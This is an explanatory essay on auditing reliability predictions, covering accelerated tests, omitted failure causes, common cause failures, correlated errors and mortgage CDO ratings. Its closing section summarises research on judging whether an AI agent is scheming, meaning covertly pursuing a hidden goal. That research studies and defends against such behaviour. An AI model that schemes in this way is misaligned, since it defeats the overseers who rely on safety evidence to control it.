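When older products don't exist, manufacturers rely on accelerated tests. Heat makes chemical reactions faster, and the standard formula for this is the Arrhenius equation. For a part that fails through one reaction, one hour at a test temperature is equivalent to

AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

hours at the normal temperature. AF stands for "acceleration factor". The temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and Eₐ is the *activation energy*, which describes how strongly the reaction responds to heat. A larger activation energy means that heating the part speeds up its ageing more.

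The seal's rate of 0.02 a year might have come from such a test, in which the manufacturer kept 100 seals in water at 80 °C for six weeks and 23 of them hardened and leaked. If household water is at 20 °C and the manufacturer assumed an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts for hardening, the acceleration factor is 111, so six weeks in the tank are equivalent to 12.7 years in a house. If 23% of seals fail in 12.7 years, the constant rate is −ln(0.77)/12.7, or about 0.02 a year.

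The result is very sensitive to the activation energy, because it appears in the exponent. With 0.6 electronvolts instead of 0.7, six weeks are equivalent to only 6.5 years. The same 23 failures then imply a rate of 0.04, and the pump's ten-year survival falls from 55% to 45%. With 0.8 electronvolts, the rate is about 0.01. Recounting the failed seals would not reveal an error in the activation energy, so the auditor has to ask where the value came from. A value that the manufacturer measured by testing these seals at several temperatures deserves far more trust than one from a textbook on rubber in general.

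Worse, seals in real houses may fail in a different way. Suppose grit in the water slowly wears them down, and heat hardly affects this process, so its activation energy is only 0.2 electronvolts. The true rates could then be as follows.

| Cause of seal failure | Failures per year at 80 °C | Failures per year at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (0.7 eV) | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| Abrasion by grit (0.2 eV) | 0.19 | 0.05 |
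| Total | 2.4 | 0.07 |

In the six-week test, about 24 seals fail, 22 by hardening and 2 by abrasion. The manufacturer applies the acceleration factor for hardening to all of them and reports a failure rate of 0.022. In a house, abrasion causes most of the failures and the true rate is 0.07. The pump has a 33% chance of surviving ten years.

A second hot test would not expose the mistake. Combining failures at 80 °C and 95 °C would give an activation energy of 0.67, reassuringly close to 0.7, and a household rate of 0.027. A test at 40 °C could expose the mistake, because abrasion would cause about two in five failures, but 100 seals would take a year to produce 18 failures. A quicker check is to cut open the seals that failed in the hot tank, along with some worn seals from real houses, and see whether they failed in the same way. This example assumes that the test water contains grit. If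 the manufacturer used clean water, the hot test could not have shown any abrasion.

Testing at high temperature can also make the predicted failure rate too high. If an adhesive stays solid at 20 °C but softens at 80 °C, the test produces failures that won't occur in normal use.

Critics of MIL-HDBK-217 found this kind of error in its treatment of temperature. The National Research Council quotes a 1993 article by Cushing arguing that engineers should model each failure mechanism separately, and that temperature changes can matter as well as the temperature level. Daily warming and cooling, for example, flexes a circuit's solder joints in a way that steady warmth does not. The magazine Electronics Cooling reports that reliance on the handbook initially led designers to limit the temperature of electronics to 60 °C in the F-22 fighter and 65 °C in the Comanche helicopter. If heat does not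 cause the failures, the extra cooling adds cost and weight for little benefit.

### Modelling the physical process

The critics prefer an approach called *physics of failure*. An engineer first lists the ways and places in which a part could fail. For each one, the engineer works out the stress at that spot from the product's loads, shape and materials, then uses a model of the damage to calculate how long the part will last. A part can fail because a single load exceeds the strength of the material or because small amounts of damage add up. For the pump's seal, the engineer would do one calculation for hardening, with water temperature as an input, and another for abrasion, with the amount of grit as an input.

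A physical model gives an auditor much more to check. A handbook rate of 0.03 for the control board includes a category for the environment, but no figure for the humidity under a kitchen sink. A physical model would state a humidity, which the auditor could measure. A physical model can also cover a new part with no failure history, provided that the part fails through a process engineers already understand. Handbook methods have to use the rate for the nearest older part, and Peter and colleagues note that this can overstate the failure rate of a new part that is better than its predecessor.

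Defenders of the handbook reply that critics expect too much of it. The handbook itself, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), is marked "for guidance only" on its front page. *Use and Application of MIL-HDBK-217* (2006) responds to what it calls misconceptions about the handbook's purpose. A proponent quoted by Peter and colleagues wrote in 1990 that the handbook "is not intended to predict field reliability". This is a fair defence of the handbook, but not of using its rates to predict field reliability, as the pump's table would. The radio example also gives little support to using the handbook only for ranking. The handbook is still quick and cheap to use, which helps explain why 80% of respondents to a 2008 survey by a US Navy centre were using it.

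A better reply is that physics of failure also has difficulties. The National Research Council concedes that engineers must already understand the failure mechanisms to use it. An engineer who had never thought of grit would calculate hardening precisely and still miss most of the failures. Peter and colleagues accept that the models may not combine several kinds of stress or several competing mechanisms well, and they attribute most of the models' weaknesses to not knowing the exact conditions of use. A physical model would therefore not have prevented the error at the start of this section, in which the manufacturer assumed 1,000 hours of use and customers used 2,000.

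The evidence for physics of failure is also thinner than the evidence against handbooks. The National Research Council states that physics of failure has often performed better, but Peter and colleagues, who tabulate handbook predictions against field results, offer no such table for physical models. They are not neutral judges, since they work at CALCE and Pecht has been publishing on physics of failure since the early 1990s. They want to abolish the handbook, whereas McLeish, in *Enhancing MIL-HDBK-217 Reliability Predictions with Physics of Failure Methods*, wants to add physical models to it. Das and Pecht later co-wrote *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (2017) with Pandian, Li and Zio. That paper still criticizes handbooks, but it discusses physics of failure as one of several alternatives, alongside testing, comparison with similar products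 and monitoring of equipment in service.

For an auditor, whether a figure is a crude rate or the output of a detailed model matters less than whether it comes with conditions the auditor can compare with the real ones. A crude rate from 5,000 pumps in ordinary houses may be better evidence than a detailed model of a seal in clean water.

### Batteries under realistic driving

Disk drives failed more often than their data sheets implied, but electric-car batteries show that real use is not always harsher than laboratory testing. Laboratories usually age a battery cell by repeatedly draining it at a constant current and recharging it until it has lost a set share of its capacity. A driver draws current in bursts, with pauses at traffic lights and a little charging whenever the car brakes. *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (Geslin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this difference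 matters.

The experiment took two years and used 92 cells of a single chemistry, all at a constant 35 °C, according to EVMagz. Some cells discharged at a constant current, and the others followed changing patterns that ranged from simple repeating pulses to artificial driving profiles and recordings of real driving. The researchers compared them at three average discharge rates. The slowest would empty a battery in ten hours and the fastest in two. Within each comparison, the average current and the voltage range were the same, so the cells differed only in how the current varied over time.

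Geslin and colleagues measured battery life as the number of full charges' worth of energy a cell delivered before it wore out. The changing patterns extended it by up to 38%, though typically by less, and their supplementary data show larger gains for more realistic patterns. InsideEVs gives rough figures for the number of full cycles. At the slowest discharge rate, cells lasted just under 1,000 cycles at constant current and 1,250 with realistic driving. At the fastest rate, they lasted just under 1,400 at constant current and over 1,600 with realistic driving.

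Converting cycles into distance introduced a separate error. The published article stated that constant-current tests could underestimate a car's lifetime by up to 195,000 miles. In *Erratum*, Geslin, Xu and colleagues (2025) corrected the unit to kilometres, which reduces the distance by more than a third. The cell measurements were unaffected, but any forecast that used the mileage would have needed correcting.

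Stanford University (2024) reports that battery researchers, including this team, had long assumed that sharp acceleration was bad for batteries. When the team applied machine learning to all its results, however, it found that short, sharp accelerations correlated with slower ageing. This does not prove that accelerating hard protects a battery, but it does show the risk in the common shortcut of asking an expert to correct the figure from an unrealistic test. Here, most experts would have lowered the laboratory figure, which was already too low.

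The study is limited as evidence about cars on the road, because its cells stayed at a steady 35 °C while cars go through winters, and one chemistry may not represent others. It does show that, for these cells, the pattern of use changed the lifetime substantially even though the average was the same. An average such as the pump's 1,000 hours a year can therefore be correct and still give the wrong failure rate. A pump that runs for three hours straight each day has the same running time as one that starts 60 times a day and runs for three minutes each time. Starting may put the most strain on the motor and the seal, or the long rests may reduce their wear. The auditor needs a test with realistic starts and stops to find out.

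Geslin and colleagues also identified the passage of time as an important cause of battery ageing. In comments published by Technology Networks, Geslin explained that batteries in buses and delivery vans age mostly from charging and discharging, because these vehicles are nearly always in use or charging. Time matters more in a private car, which stands idle for most of the day, so the same battery needs a different calculation for each kind of owner.

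The pump's predicted ten-year survival fell from 55% to 30% on the assumption that all wear is proportional to running time. But the control board may have power day and night, and age at 0.03 a year however much the pump runs. At 2,000 hours, the seal's rate would then double to 0.04 and the bearing's to 0.02, while the board's would stay the same. The total would be 0.09, and 41% of pumps would last ten years. The warranty requires 40%, so the manufacturer could go ahead by a narrow margin, whereas it would have stopped if it had relied on the 30% figure. Warranty records that give both the age and the running hours of each failed board would help to separate the two cases, because boards that age with time will fail at similar ages in busy and quiet households.

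## Components that the model leaves out

Suppose the auditor has confirmed all three failure rates in the AI's table under the conditions in real houses. Tap water also slowly corrodes the pump's metal housing until the pump leaks and stops, but the table has no line for corrosion. At a rate of 0.04 a year, corrosion reduces pump survival as much as the missing motor winding did in the earlier example, so 37% of pumps last ten years instead of the predicted 55%. The seal, the bearing and the control board still pass their checks because their rates are correct.

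Cautious ranges for the listed parts don't help either. The ranges that the auditor checked earlier put ten-year survival between 43% and 65%, but survival was guaranteed to fall within that range only if the list was complete. The 37% figure is outside that range.

Because any single failure stops the pump, adding a missing cause can only lower its survival. If the missing causes have a combined rate of m a year, the share of pumps that last ten years is

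e^(−0.6) · e^(−10m)

and the second factor is never more than 1. The auditor can't know what is missing, but can ask whether everything missing could add up to enough to change the decision. The manufacturer can afford the warranty if 40% of pumps last ten years, which allows a total rate of 0.092 a year. That leaves 0.032 for all the causes missing from the table, about half the combined rate of those in it.

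### Why people overlook the gaps

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people allow for missing causes. Their fault tree for a car that fails to start had seven main branches: a weak battery, faults in the starting system, the ignition system and the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cars that would not start and to say how many belonged under each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of these branches.

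The missing causes still stop cars, so the second group should have moved those causes' whole share to "all other problems". To take invented numbers, if mechanics with the full tree put 45 cars under the three branches missing from the shorter tree and 5 under "all other problems", those with the shorter tree should put 50 under "all other problems". The second group moved only part of the share, and since the answers had to add up to 100, the rest went to the branches still on the page. *Fault Trees* describes people as "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out.

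People also thought a branch of the tree more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches, although nothing about cars had changed. If the AI had split the pump's control board into "capacitors, 0.02" and "relay, 0.01", the total would be the same, but a reviewer might worry more about the board. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, so asking the AI for a longer explanation of the same three parts may not make it easier to notice a missing fourth part.

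The mechanics had to divide up failures and weren't asked to look for missing causes, which an auditor would do deliberately. But the mechanics' tree included a line for other causes, which the pump's table lacks.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for the low estimates. The first is availability. People judge how common something is by what comes to mind, and they may not think of a cause that isn't on the page. The second is ambiguity. A mechanic whose tree lacks an ignition branch might count a bad spark plug as an engine problem, which moves some of the ignition branch's share to a branch that remains. The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

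To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, the researchers varied how believable the story behind the tree was, and observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into branches. Availability was a broad threat to the estimates, and ambiguity made them worse wherever the tree's designer could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the error, although the participants had clear ideas about what a believable fault tree looks like.

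If this carries over to audits, telling reviewers to distrust the AI's table will do little good by itself. They need specific causes to consider, such as the reasons customers gave for returning older pumps. They also need to know which failures each line covers. For example, a reviewer may assume that the seal's 0.02 includes seals torn by a shaft that corrosion has roughened, when the laboratory counted only seals that hardened.

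### LED lamps and their drivers

An LED usually dims slowly over tens of thousands of hours, and laboratories can measure how fast. In the early years of LED lighting, many manufacturers used this measurement as the lifetime of the whole lamp. The Next Generation Lighting Industry Alliance's *LED Luminaire Lifetime* (2010), written with the US Department of Energy, called this misleading and said the true lifetime of LED systems was unknown. It attributed the practice partly to ambitious marketing and partly to many manufacturers' dependence on anecdotal numbers. The Department's 2014 edition acknowledged that relying on dimming had sometimes led to unrealistic claims.

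A complete light fitting, or luminaire, also has optics, wiring and a driver, the electronics that supply the LEDs with current. The fact sheet *Luminaire Reliability* explains that the standard North American test, LM-80, measures only how much the LED itself dims during the test period. It does not cover moisture, extreme temperatures, voltage fluctuations, driver failure, or damage to the wires that connect the LEDs to the fitting. The U.S. Department of Energy's *SSL Postings* noted in 2011 that LEDs that could last 100,000 hours are largely wasted if the driver or the optics fail much earlier.

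The department's guidance therefore recommends a separate rating for sudden failures. LEDs Magazine gives the example of "F10 at 30,000 hours", which means 10% of the luminaires will have failed suddenly by then. If such failures came at a constant rate, 30% of the luminaires would have failed by 100,000 hours, however slowly their LEDs dimmed. According to LightNow's *LightingEurope Tackles LED Luminaires Dirty Little Secret* (2025), a European industry body was still urging manufacturers last year to publish the driver's expected failure rate next to the dimming figure.

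The omitted parts could also make the figure for the listed part wrong. *SSL Postings* adds that a failing driver or other component can cause the LEDs to fail early, and several of the conditions in the fact sheet can speed up dimming. An LED that met its rating on a test bench might therefore fall short of it inside a hot fitting with a poor driver.

Dimming probably became the measure of lifetime because laboratories had a way to test it. The same could easily happen with the pump. An auditor should ask whether the table lists the parts that fail most often or the parts that somebody had data on.

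### The reactor study and its reviewers

The LED makers' model had only one part, but a nuclear reactor has so many that nobody can follow every way it might fail. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, calculated how likely a reactor's core was to melt. It combined fault trees with event trees, which trace what could follow from a single fault. In 1977 the commission appointed a group of outside experts to review the study. The group included past critics, past defenders and people new to the dispute.

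In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but found serious faults in how the study had applied it. A reactor has perhaps billions of paths from a first fault to a final accident, and the study included relatively few. The reviewers considered completeness impossible "in a mathematical sense", but they wanted reasonable assurance that only small contributions were missing. They counted a contribution as significant if it at least doubled the overall risk.

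The study considered some of the missing paths and then dropped them. A reviewer can check these by estimating their probabilities and adding them up. The study reported that the total was small, and Lewis and colleagues had no reason to doubt this, though they had not verified it independently. But they were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start were negligible, as the study had claimed, even after reading other experts' comments.

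Accident paths that nobody had thought of were harder to assess, so the group looked to experience. In the three years since the study appeared, nobody had found a new path that doubled or tripled the risk. Several hundred reactor-years without a core melt also set an upper limit on the chance of one, and the study's estimate was less than a hundred times below that limit. If unlisted accidents were common enough to matter, some warning signs might already have appeared. The group knew of none, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some members concluded that unknown paths could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty", and one, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever give such confidence for so complex a system.

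Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The study dealt inadequately with common cause failures, which made the risk look smaller, but it also left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the risk look larger. The pump's table could overstate the risk in the same way if many owners replace a worn seal before it leaks. The reviewers were sure, however, that the study understated its uncertainty, which it put at a factor of 5.

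The industry disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than 4 times too low, but it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compared the study with operating experience, cites an industry report that concluded more mildly that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". The commission sided with its reviewers and, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

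### Allowing for a flawed analysis

Lewis and colleagues said that the error bounds were too narrow but could not say by how much. The formula that Ord and colleagues use to allow for an unsound argument can put a rough number on such doubts. In their example, a report states a risk of one in a billion, and the reader puts both the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw at one in a thousand. The formula then gives

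P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001

or just over one in a million. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the report's authors refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the reader's total would still be about one in a million.

The one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw has some basis. Ord and colleagues cite research on retractions in biomedicine, which estimated that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones get. Most retractions follow honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. Even with a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about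 0.3%.

That analysis did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected argument put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw does not mean that the danger was real.

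For the pump, the size of the allowance matters less than how the manufacturer uses it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the table omits something as damaging as corrosion. Expected survival is then 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 37%, or 51%, which is above the 40% that the warranty requires. But there is still a one-in-five chance that only 37% of the pumps last and the warranty loses money, so the manufacturer should look at both outcomes, not just the average.

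### Whether the allowance is arbitrary

One objection is that the reader made up both figures of one in a thousand, and nobody can measure the true values. If the chance of a flaw is instead one in 10,000 and the risk given a flaw is one in 100,000, the total is only two in a billion. If both are one in 100, the total is one in 10,000, which is 50,000 times higher.

Lewis and colleagues found the same kind of problem inside WASH-1400. To estimate how often three neighbouring control rods would all fail, the study averaged the logarithms of a very low figure, about 10⁻¹², and a high one, about 10⁻⁶, to get 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given roughly 10⁻⁶, a thousand times more. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind" and recommended giving bounds when the data can't support a single number.

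The objection succeeds against anyone who treats "one in a million" as a measurement, which Ord and colleagues do not. They think it highly unlikely that anyone could find accurate values for the two inputs, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how a reader should treat the report. The one-in-a-billion figure is a fair estimate of the real risk only if the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, is well below one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the risk given a flaw must be well below one in a million, and someone would have to argue for that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, although no review of an argument could make a reader that sure it had no flaw.

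Leaving the allowance out is still an arbitrary choice, because it amounts to setting the chance of a flaw at zero, the one value that the evidence clearly rules out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. Somebody had to decide whether to launch, and without large statistical trials, rough, contested probabilities were all that anyone had.

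When an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the analysis should raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Critics also object that doubt could just as well lower the risk, which is right for a moderate probability, where the direction depends on what the analysis might have missed. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning about very small risks to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the stated figure at face value, the remaining 10% raises the risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

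A decision can still be made when the range for the allowance is wide. If the pump's missing causes could plausibly add between 0.005 and 0.025 a year to its failure rate, between 43% and 52% of pumps last ten years, and the manufacturer can offer the warranty at either end of that range. If they could add as much as 0.05, the auditor has to look for them.

### How to look for missing parts

A fault tree works backwards from a failure, so its author has to think of each cause. An auditor can look for missed causes with an event tree, which works forwards from a starting condition. For the pump, the auditor would take conditions such as hard water, frost, a power cut or a year without use, and ask what each would do to every part. Someone who follows water through the pump will reach the metal housing, even if nobody listed corrosion as a cause of failure.

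Records from other products supply causes that people fail to think of, which is the weakness Russo and Kolzow identified. For example, an auditor can sort an older pump's returns by cause and check which causes are missing from the new table. These records can't show failures that are new to the design.

To estimate how many causes a list leaves out, a second analyst or a language model can draw up another list without seeing the first. Suppose the first list has 12 causes, the second has 10, and 8 appear on both. The second list then includes two-thirds of the causes on the first. If the two lists are independent, the second should also include about two-thirds of all the causes, which puts the total at about 15. The two lists contain 14 different causes between them, so about one is probably still missing. But analysts tend to think of the same causes and miss the same ones, which increases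 the overlap and makes the estimate of what is missing too low.

Ord and colleagues recommend going further and having other people reach the result by a different argument. If each of two arguments has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in their example drops to about two in a billion. Two analyses that start from the same list of parts are not independent, because both omit any part missing from the list. Ord and colleagues also suggest pitting a "red" team, which tries to demonstrate a risk, against a "blue" team, which tries to assess it objectively. Either approach requires a model that outsiders can follow. Lewis and colleagues called WASH-1400 "inscrutable" and complained that this had made it very difficult to review.

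The manufacturer can also run 100 pumps in ordinary houses for a year and look for failures from unlisted causes. If there are none, the combined rate of the missing causes is probably below 0.03 a year, since at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This is just under the 0.032 that the warranty allows. But the calculation assumes a constant failure rate. If corrosion takes four years to eat through the housing, a one-year test will miss it.

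Even a careful search by experts can miss the largest component. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. A reviewer who checked each of the bomb's ingredients might have caught this. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactive decay. A similar review could not have caught his omission, because nobody had yet discovered that radioactive decay produces heat.

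## Components that fail together and estimates that err together

Adding a second control board raised the pump's predicted ten-year survival from 55% to 69%. That calculation multiplied the two boards' chances of failure, which is correct only if the boards fail independently. Even a complete table of correct failure rates would not show whether they do.

A power surge that destroys both boards makes their failures dependent, even if 0.03 a year is exactly the right rate for each. This dependence changes what the model should predict. Estimates can also err together. The rates for the seal and the bearing both assume 1,000 hours of use a year, so both are too low if households run their pumps for 2,000 hours, even if a worn seal has no effect on the bearing. Correlated errors like these change how far the prediction is likely to be from the truth.

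### Common cause failure

A *common cause failure* occurs when several parts fail because of one shared cause. Both of the pump's boards could fail because of a surge, a damp cupboard, a bad batch of capacitors or an installer who wires both wrongly. An analyst who knows the cause can add it to the fault tree as a separate event, like the power supply that both boards shared in the earlier example.

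For shared causes that nobody can list one by one, engineers use the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from causes that disable all the units at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of two units fails with probability p when someone needs it, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If a tenth of each generator's failures are shared, both fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often, and nearly all of these double failures come from shared causes. A third identical generator would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it too. Buying the second generator from a different maker and putting it in a different room could help much more,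 since both reduce the shared fraction, β.

Testing one generator at a time measures p but not β. An auditor could start one generator 100,000 times and confirm the failure rate of one in 1,000 by counting about 100 failures, but the expected count would be the same whether β was 0 or 1. To measure β, the auditor needs data from occasions when both generators had to start. Even with a β of 0.1, 10,000 such occasions would produce only about one joint failure, so analysts often have to estimate β from records of similar equipment.

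The same β matters far less for the pump. If a tenth of board failures are shared, the chance of losing both boards within ten years rises from 6.7% to 8.4%, and ten-year survival falls from 69% to 68%. The effect is small because a quarter of the boards fail within ten years, so two unrelated failures are already fairly common. Shared causes distort estimates most when the backups are individually very reliable.

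### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even if the auditor knows nothing about β, the individual probabilities limit the total. For events with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and any dependence at all between them,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

the largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper limit on the first line holds because the events cannot all happen together more often than the rarest of them happens. The upper limit on the second line is the sum of the individual probabilities, reached when no two events coincide. The possibilities for the two generators are as follows.

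| How the failures are related | Both fail, per million demands | At least one fails, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 2,000 |
| Independent | 1 | 1,999 |
| A tenth shared | 101 | 1,899 |
| Always together | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Assuming independence can therefore understate the risk a thousandfold at an AND gate here, but hardly at an OR gate over rare failures, where the total calculated that way is already close to its maximum. If the failures are dependent, that OR total can be too high, but by no more than a factor equal to the number of events. An auditor with limited time should look for shared causes in the minimal cut sets that contain two or more failures, since those are the AND gates.

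The original pump, with one board, has only an OR gate. However its three failures depend on one another, between 26% and 54% of pumps stop within ten years. At least 46% survive, so an error about dependence alone can't push survival below the 40% the warranty needs. A seal leak that drips onto the control board doesn't affect the forecast if the leak has already stopped the pump. But the bounds assume that the individual failure probabilities are correct. If a seal leaks slowly for months while the pump still runs, and the drips ruin boards that would otherwise have lasted, the board's own failure rate is higher than 0.03 and the auditor has to correct it before using the bounds.

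### Errors in the same direction

The square-root rule for the error in a product assumed that the errors in its factors were independent. If they aren't, each pair of factors adds a term. Write sᵢ for ln fᵢ, the typical error of factor i on the log scale, and ρᵢⱼ for the correlation between the errors of factors i and j. The product is then typically wrong by

f = exp √[Σ sᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ]

where the second sum runs over all pairs. With n equally uncertain factors and the same correlation ρ between every two, this becomes f₁ raised to the power √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). Five factors that are each typically off by a factor of 2 give a product that is off by 4.7 if the errors are independent, 15 if the correlation is 0.5, and 32 if the errors are fully correlated. A correlation of only 0.1 already gives 6.3.

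Correlated errors affect sums less. If the pump's three rates each have a typical error of 20%, their total has an error of about 12% when the errors are independent and 20% when they are fully correlated. Even full correlation only keeps the errors from cancelling, so the total's percentage error is no larger than that of each rate.

Errors usually correlate because the estimates share an input, such as one handbook, one test run at high temperature or one engineer's optimism. When the auditor can identify the input, the best remedy is to give it its own line in the table. If the table lists failure rates per hour and puts hours of use on a separate line, a mistake in the hours appears once, with its own range, instead of in several rates. Errors can also be negatively correlated, so that they offset each other in the total. If warranty records establish how many pumps failed in total, and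 technicians sometimes mistake a worn bearing for a worn seal, the seal rate is too high by as much as the bearing rate is too low, and the total is still right.

Dependence also affects the audit itself. Suppose a reviewer makes 20 checks, each of which is right 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 checks are right. If they aren't, the chance could be anything from 0 to 95%. It is 95% if the checks always fail together, for example because they all rely on one misleading data source, but then all 20 are wrong the other 5% of the time. It is 0 if no two checks are ever wrong together, because then exactly one is wrong every time. The average number of wrong checks is one in all these cases. To have a 95% chance that all 20 are right however the mistakes are related, the reviewer needs each check to be right 99.75% of the time.

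### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used what was in effect an AND gate to turn risky mortgages into securities with the highest credit rating. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time and the junior claim 19%. If the bonds always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time, so the senior claim is no safer than either bond.

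A *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO, pools many debts and sells investors slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. Banks also pooled slices of existing mortgage securities and divided the new pool into slices. Agencies rated these slices using a *Gaussian copula*. This model draws a random number from a bell curve for each borrower, with a chosen correlation between the numbers, and counts a borrower as defaulting if their number falls below a threshold.

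The correlation was hard to measure. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, reports that the 2001 version of Standard & Poor's software used a correlation of 0.3 for two companies in the same industry and 0 for companies in different ones, while raising the default probabilities to allow for a general downturn. The agency had few past defaults to estimate from, and chose 0.3 partly because it gave results similar to those of its previous method. When CDOs of mortgage securities appeared, all three large agencies divided the work between two teams. One rated the mortgage securities, and the other used those ratings as inputs and analysed the CDO largely as if it were an ordinary one. Both teams used their established methods, and neither had developed one for the new combination.

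The ratings implied very low risk. In Fitch's historical data on corporate bonds, a AAA bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. Coval and colleagues report that in 2007 alone Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA slices of CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans. Of 30 such slices that Merrill Lynch had underwritten that year, 27 fell from AAA to "junk", a category in which Fitch's ten-year default rates start at about 10%. A downgrade is a revised prediction, not a default, but a fall from AAA to junk raised the implied risk at least fiftyfold. By October 2008, losses on these CDOs were an estimated $290 billion, the largest single category of loss in the crisis, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by MacKenzie.

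Correlation is only part of the cause. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years and a correlation of 0.2 between defaults within each pool. They then pooled the middle slices and sliced them again. The table gives the ratings, without plus and minus signs, when one assumption at a time is wrong.

| Security | As assumed | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% |
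|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top slice of a bond pool | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Middle slice of a bond pool | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Middle slice after second slicing | AAA | B | C | BBB | below the scale |

Either mistake alone causes a large loss on the twice-sliced security. Tripling the correlation to 0.6 removes a quarter of its expected payoff, and doubling the default chance removes half. Both assumptions were in fact too favourable. The pools held mortgages from the same regions and years, which made simultaneous defaults more likely, and borrowers had become worse risks. Loans were growing relative to home values, and more of them came with little or no documentation. A reviewer could have found that the assumed default chance was too low by checking only the default rates.

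One crisis also can't show exactly how much each mistake contributed. Suppose 2% of borrowers default in nine periods out of ten, and 32% default in the tenth because house prices fall everywhere. The average is 5%, so an agency that assumed 5% had the right default rate but was wrong to ignore how defaults cluster. Someone who saw only the bad period would conclude that the rate was wrong. The decline in lending standards is better evidence that the rates were wrong, because it was separate from the fall in prices.

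### Safety evidence with a shared assumption

A similar problem arises when people combine research results to judge whether an AI system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on the next, more capable agent. This research would produce an overall probability that the new agent is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The paper argues that this probability could be badly overconfident even if every individual result is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

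In the paper's example, ten studies each provide evidence that the new agent is not scheming, but all of them rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and each study would double the odds that the agent is safe if the theory is right. Ten independent doublings bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.1%. But if the reader, having read all ten, still sees a one-in-ten chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless, the chance of scheming is

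0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about fifty times as high. A hundred more studies based on the same theory would leave it at 5%.

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such correlation: agents with the same training, human reviewers with the same biases, and research methods with the same assumptions. Some of it is easy to spot, as when two studies use the same technique. Other dependence may involve a whole group of studies without showing up in any pair. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two determine the third.

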